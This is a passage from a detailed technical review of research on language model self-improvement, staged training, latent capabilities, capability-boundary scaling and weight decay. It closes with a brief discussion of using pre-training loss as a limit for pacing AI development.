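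Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves and name three examples, but their detailed results clearly support this only for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model. The other two had small positive gaps with most methods. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) later found that a 1-billion-parameter model often changed correct answers to wrong ones, while models of 12 billion or more made better use of their own feedback. It also cites studies in which models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did improve, so any size threshold probably depends on the task and the model family.

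### Where self-improvement fails

There was almost no gap on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering added less than half a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same knowledge to recognise a fact as to recall it. But they report results only for the quicker judging method, which had been less reliable on maths.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give a reason to doubt that explanation. They taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, though this difference usually disappeared with enough training. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern on basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. This does not show that models can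 improve themselves on trivia, because the wrong scores did not come from the model, and its own mistakes may be harder for it to spot.

Sudoku was a more surprising failure, because checking a finished grid is much easier than solving one. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, most models gained nothing. The exceptions were among the largest models, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, which went from 8.8% correct to 25.8% after filtering. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models struggled to check grids because their pre-training data contained many examples of people checking maths but few of people checking sudoku.

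Where self-improvement worked, it soon stopped. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Part of the first round's gain in the two smaller models came from learning the required answer format rather than from better reasoning. Later work is partly consistent with these results. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found a positive gap on three test sets when a model's most common answer was used as the judge's choice. The model in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also predicts that progress slows as the gap shrinks, but the gap can settle above zero.

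Repeated rounds also made the answers less varied. A single attempt became more likely to succeed, but the chance that at least one of many attempts would be right fell. Variety did not fall when the researchers used the true answers in place of the model's judgements. It still fell when a larger model judged the answers, because that model accepted some wrong ones and the smaller model learned to repeat them.

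## Measuring how capabilities arise, 2025 to 2026

Most of Zhang's work in 2024 dealt with one stage of training at a time. In four papers from 2025 and 2026, Zhang, Kakade and other co-authors studied how the stages combine, particularly how much of a finished model's ability comes from pre-training. Two of the papers date from June 2025. Zhenting Qi, also at Harvard, is first author of one. Jikai Jin is first author of the other, which he wrote with Vasilis Syrgkanis; both are at Stanford. Zhang is last author of both papers, which often indicates a supervising role.

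### Following models through every stage

Researchers who study post-training usually start from a model that a company has released. They rarely know exactly how the company trained it, so they cannot easily tell which results come from their own work and which from the earlier training. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, avoided this problem by training more than 100 models from scratch, most with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. They released the models and all the training data, and gave an oral presentation of the work at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in San Diego on 5 December 2025.

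The researchers trained the models in four stages. They began with general web text, continued pre-training on web pages about maths, and then fine-tuned the models on worked answers to maths problems. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model only if its final answer was right. They varied the length of each stage to see what it contributed.

A well-known rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to pre-train on about 20 tokens of data per parameter. Pre-training on more data still helped, but the gains became small at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. The 1-billion-parameter model's average score on language tests rose from about 46% to 52% as its data grew from 20 billion to 80 billion tokens, and by less than one point more at 160 billion. The benefit after fine-tuning levelled off too. On maths problems, the model's most common answer out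 of 16 was right 8% of the time with 20 billion tokens of pre-training, 15% with 80 billion and 17% with 320 billion. Several scores on other kinds of reasoning fell after 160 billion.

The 20-to-1 rule did not always produce the better finished model. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens follows the rule exactly and takes about as much computation as a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion. After both kinds of post-training, the larger model solved 15.7% of the maths problems and the smaller one 20.1%. When both sizes were trained on 160 billion tokens, the larger one led by 27.8% to 17.5%. Qi and colleagues conclude that size helps only once a model has had enough data. But the larger model's jump from 15.7% to 27.8% is so abrupt that an unlucky run at 80 billion tokens could explain part of it.

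Continued pre-training on 50 billion tokens of maths text raised a fine-tuned model's score on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K from 6.0% to 19.3%, but also made the model forget some of its general knowledge. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with general text reduced the forgetting and raised the maths score to 21.0%, while replacing 1.6 billion lowered it to 16.2% and replacing 16 billion lowered it to 15.2%. The uneven pattern suggests that chance played a part. The paper recommends replaying about 5% of general text, which matches the best result only as a share of the original 160 billion tokens of pre-training, since 8 billion tokens is 16% of the 50-billion-token mixture.

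Too much post-training also hurt performance. Repeating the same 100,000 fine-tuning examples improved maths results up to about eight passes, but results on other kinds of reasoning peaked at two to four and then fell. Heavy fine-tuning also reduced the gains from reinforcement learning. After about four passes of reinforcement learning, the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right began to fall, while right answers became more common on problems the model could already solve. Qi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning beyond this point mainly makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. Zhang's earlier study of self-improvement had found a similar loss of variety.

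The project also casts doubt on the common shortcut of studying a snapshot from a longer training run instead of completing a separate, shorter one. At 40 billion tokens, the snapshot and the completed run scored almost the same on language tests, at 49.1% and 49.4%. After fine-tuning, the completed run solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition maths, in at least one of 16 attempts, while the snapshot solved 9.4%. A completed run ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which the snapshot has missed.

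Qi and colleagues suggest tracking progress during post-training with fewer resources by using scores from a separate 8-billion-parameter model that rates answers without seeing the correct ones. On most tasks, its ratings correlated with accuracy at roughly 0.62 to 0.84. None of these results covers models above 4 billion parameters or post-training for safety, coding or tool use.

### Inferring hidden abilities from benchmark scores

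Training from scratch gave clean comparisons, but only of small models. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) instead analysed models built by others in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, listed the scores of 4,576 models on the same six benchmarks. These scores are so strongly correlated that three numbers per model account for about 97% of the variation.

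Those three numbers need not be three real abilities. Many models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, and a strong base model raises several scores at once. Jin and colleagues therefore compared versions of the same base model with each other, and then looked for a pattern that several base models shared. They describe the hidden abilities *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ with three equations:

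*z*₁ = *w*₁*ε*₁

*z*₂ = *a* *z*₁ + *w*₂*ε*₂

*z*₃ = *b* *z*₁ + *c* *z*₂ + *w*₃*ε*₃

Each *ε* is a separate source of variation, such as a developer's choice of fine-tuning data. A change in the first ability can affect the other two, but a change in the third affects neither.

To find the order, the method first splits the scores for each base model into independent sources, which are not yet matched to abilities. It then looks for one set of abilities, common to all the base models, in which the first depends on one source, the second on at most two and the third on at most three. It tries every way of matching sources to abilities and keeps the one that fits best.

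The method requires strong assumptions. The benchmark scores must be weighted sums of the hidden abilities, with the same weights for every base model. The causal order must also be the same, although the strength of each link may differ. The sources must be nearly independent and must not follow a bell curve, because the method cannot separate sources that do. The fit was good for four base models, with a violation score of 0.04, where zero is perfect. The researchers left out a fifth, Qwen2-7B, which seemed to follow a different pattern.

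They interpret the first ability as general problem-solving, the second as following instructions and the third as advanced maths. For versions of Llama-3-8B, the second equation is

*z*₂ = 2.76 *z*₁ + 24 *ε*₂

In this group, *z*₁ typically varies by about 5.7 and *ε*₂ by 1. Differences in general ability (*z*₁) therefore shift instruction following by about 16 points, while differences in the source specific to instruction following (*ε*₂) shift it by 24. This fits the researchers' view that developers can change instruction following fairly easily after pre-training.

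If the order is right, training a model to follow instructions should also improve its maths. Jin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on about 500 examples from IFEval, a benchmark of explicit instructions such as limits on length or format.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Hardest MATH problems before | Hardest MATH problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
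| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

Of the four base models in the analysis, only the two Qwen models improved in maths. Llama-3-8B's maths score did not change, and Gemma was not included. The paper predicts a weaker effect for Llama models. However, in a blog post about the work, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) report a noticeable gain in maths for all three models they tested there, including Llama-3-8B, which the table does not support.

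The labels are also imprecise. The "instruction following" ability mixes IFEval and maths scores, so part of its link to maths may come from how the method defines it. When the researchers added two smaller base models, that link remained, but the first ability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. The step from general ability to instruction following is therefore less well supported than the link to maths.

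*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of this kind because their hidden factors may simply stand in for model size, and because scores probably respond to their causes along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Comparing versions of the same base model largely avoids the first problem, since the versions are about the same size, but the second still applies to Jin's equations.

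### The best score for a given amount of computation

Jin and colleagues had found an S-shaped relationship between pre-training computation and scores on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026), with Zhang and Jin as joint first authors, extended this work. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones to try to predict what score a developer can reach after post-training, given a budget for pre-training.

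They define a capability boundary as the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores at a given amount of pre-training computation. Only about 2% of models should do better. They chose this over the highest score because a few freak results could otherwise determine the answer. For *C* FLOPs, the boundary is

*q*(*C*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *β* log₁₀ *C*))

Here *y*₀ is the lowest score on the curve, *L* is the most that computation can add, and *a* and *β* set the curve's position and steepness. If *y*₀ is 0.1, *L* is 0.8, *β* is 1.5 and the curve's midpoint is at 10^24 FLOPs, the boundary is 50% at that midpoint. It rises 25 points to 75% at 10^25 FLOPs, but only another 11 points, to 86%, at 10^26.

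To fit the curve, the researchers penalise a score above it 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. The curve settles where these penalties balance, with about 98% of models below it. At 10^24 FLOPs, roughly what it takes to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens, they estimated these boundaries:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
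| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition maths in the set | 53.9% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

A developer with this budget could therefore reach about 83% on IFEval and 54% on MATH Level 5, but only with post-training as good as the best in the data, and typical models score lower.

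Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries last by fitting them to one period and checking them against the next, using four periods that ended in March 2025. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models above the boundary stayed between 0% and 4%, close to the intended 2%. This check cannot reveal much about a boundary that is too high, because the share cannot fall below zero. A second measure, which also accounts for how far scores lie from the boundary, was stable too. Results on IFEval drifted somewhat, and the maths boundary kept rising.

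In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. The rise on MMLU-Pro is consistent with a stable boundary at a given amount of computation, because developers can train a model of the same size on more data, which uses more computation.

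Some of the rise in maths scores could come from models having seen test questions in training. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on MATH-500, an older test, with scores on the 2025 AIME, a US maths competition. If leaked questions had inflated the AIME scores, models released after the competition should do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict. They did slightly better. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15, with 90 models), but a modest effect remains possible.

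### Keeping the boundaries up to date

Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe or model design could raise the boundary without extra computation. More than 2% of newer models would then score above the old boundary, as happened in maths.

The four stable benchmarks showed little sign of such a change. The periods were short, so a slow change would be easy to miss. But Zhang and colleagues also tested open models released up to March 2026, and outside maths the models' best scores mostly stayed below the old boundaries. This may be because recent improvements in training mainly help with skills such as maths and programming, which those four benchmarks measure poorly.

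Boundaries can move, so researchers have to keep measuring them, but testing every new model is expensive. Zhang and colleagues developed a method for choosing which models to test. It favours models that most reduce uncertainty about the curve relative to the cost of testing them, and it spreads its choices across different levels of computation. With about 20% of the full testing budget, the method gave nearly the same boundaries as testing every model, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MUSR.

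### When a worse base model learns better

Developers usually choose the pre-training settings that give the lowest loss, assuming that the best base model will also be the best after post-training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that this is not always true in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, which appeared at ICML in Seoul. Zhang is the third of the paper's four authors.

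Weight decay is a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. At each step, the training program adjusts a parameter *θ* to reduce errors and also shrinks it slightly:

new *θ* = *θ* − *γu* − *γλθ*

Here *u* is the adjustment that reduces errors, *γ* is the learning rate (which sets the size of each step), and *λ* is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, a parameter that received no other adjustments would keep about 90% of its value after 1,000 steps, compared with about 37% with a weight decay of 1.0.

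The researchers trained five groups of models, varying only the weight decay within each group. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks, six of which required step-by-step reasoning, and compared the weight decay that was best for pre-training loss with the one that was best for those six tasks.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for pre-training loss | Best after fine-tuning |
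|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the longer training run, the default weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, 2.609. Raising it to 0.3 increased the loss to 2.621, so the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. Raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.706, and the probability was about 9% lower than with the default. Yet both of these models did noticeably better than the default one after fine-tuning. In three of the five groups, some models with worse loss overtook models with better loss after fine-tuning. This did not happen in the 4-billion-parameter group, where the same weight decay was best before and after fine-tuning.

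Han and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the improvement. Stronger weight decay made it easier for a simple classifier to read the topic or mood of a text from the model's internal state, so fine-tuning may have better-organised information to build on. It also simplified some of the calculations that relate words to each other, and narrowed the gap between the model's performance on its training text and on new text. The experiments do not establish which of these effects, if any, causes the improvement.

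A weight decay of 1.0 is well supported for small models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and stronger weight decay kept its advantage when the researchers changed other training settings. The evidence for 0.3 comes from a single group of models. No model had more than 4 billion parameters, and the researchers accept that lower loss may matter more than adaptability in very large models or much longer training runs.

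The result is relevant to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for slowing AI development when safety work falls behind. Companies would set common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Han's experiments illustrate one difficulty, which is that two models with nearly the same loss can differ in ability after further training. Nobody has shown how large that difference would be in the most capable models.

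The weight decay paper, the latest record of Zhang's position, lists Zhang at Harvard in 2026 but does not indicate whether Zhang has completed the PhD.
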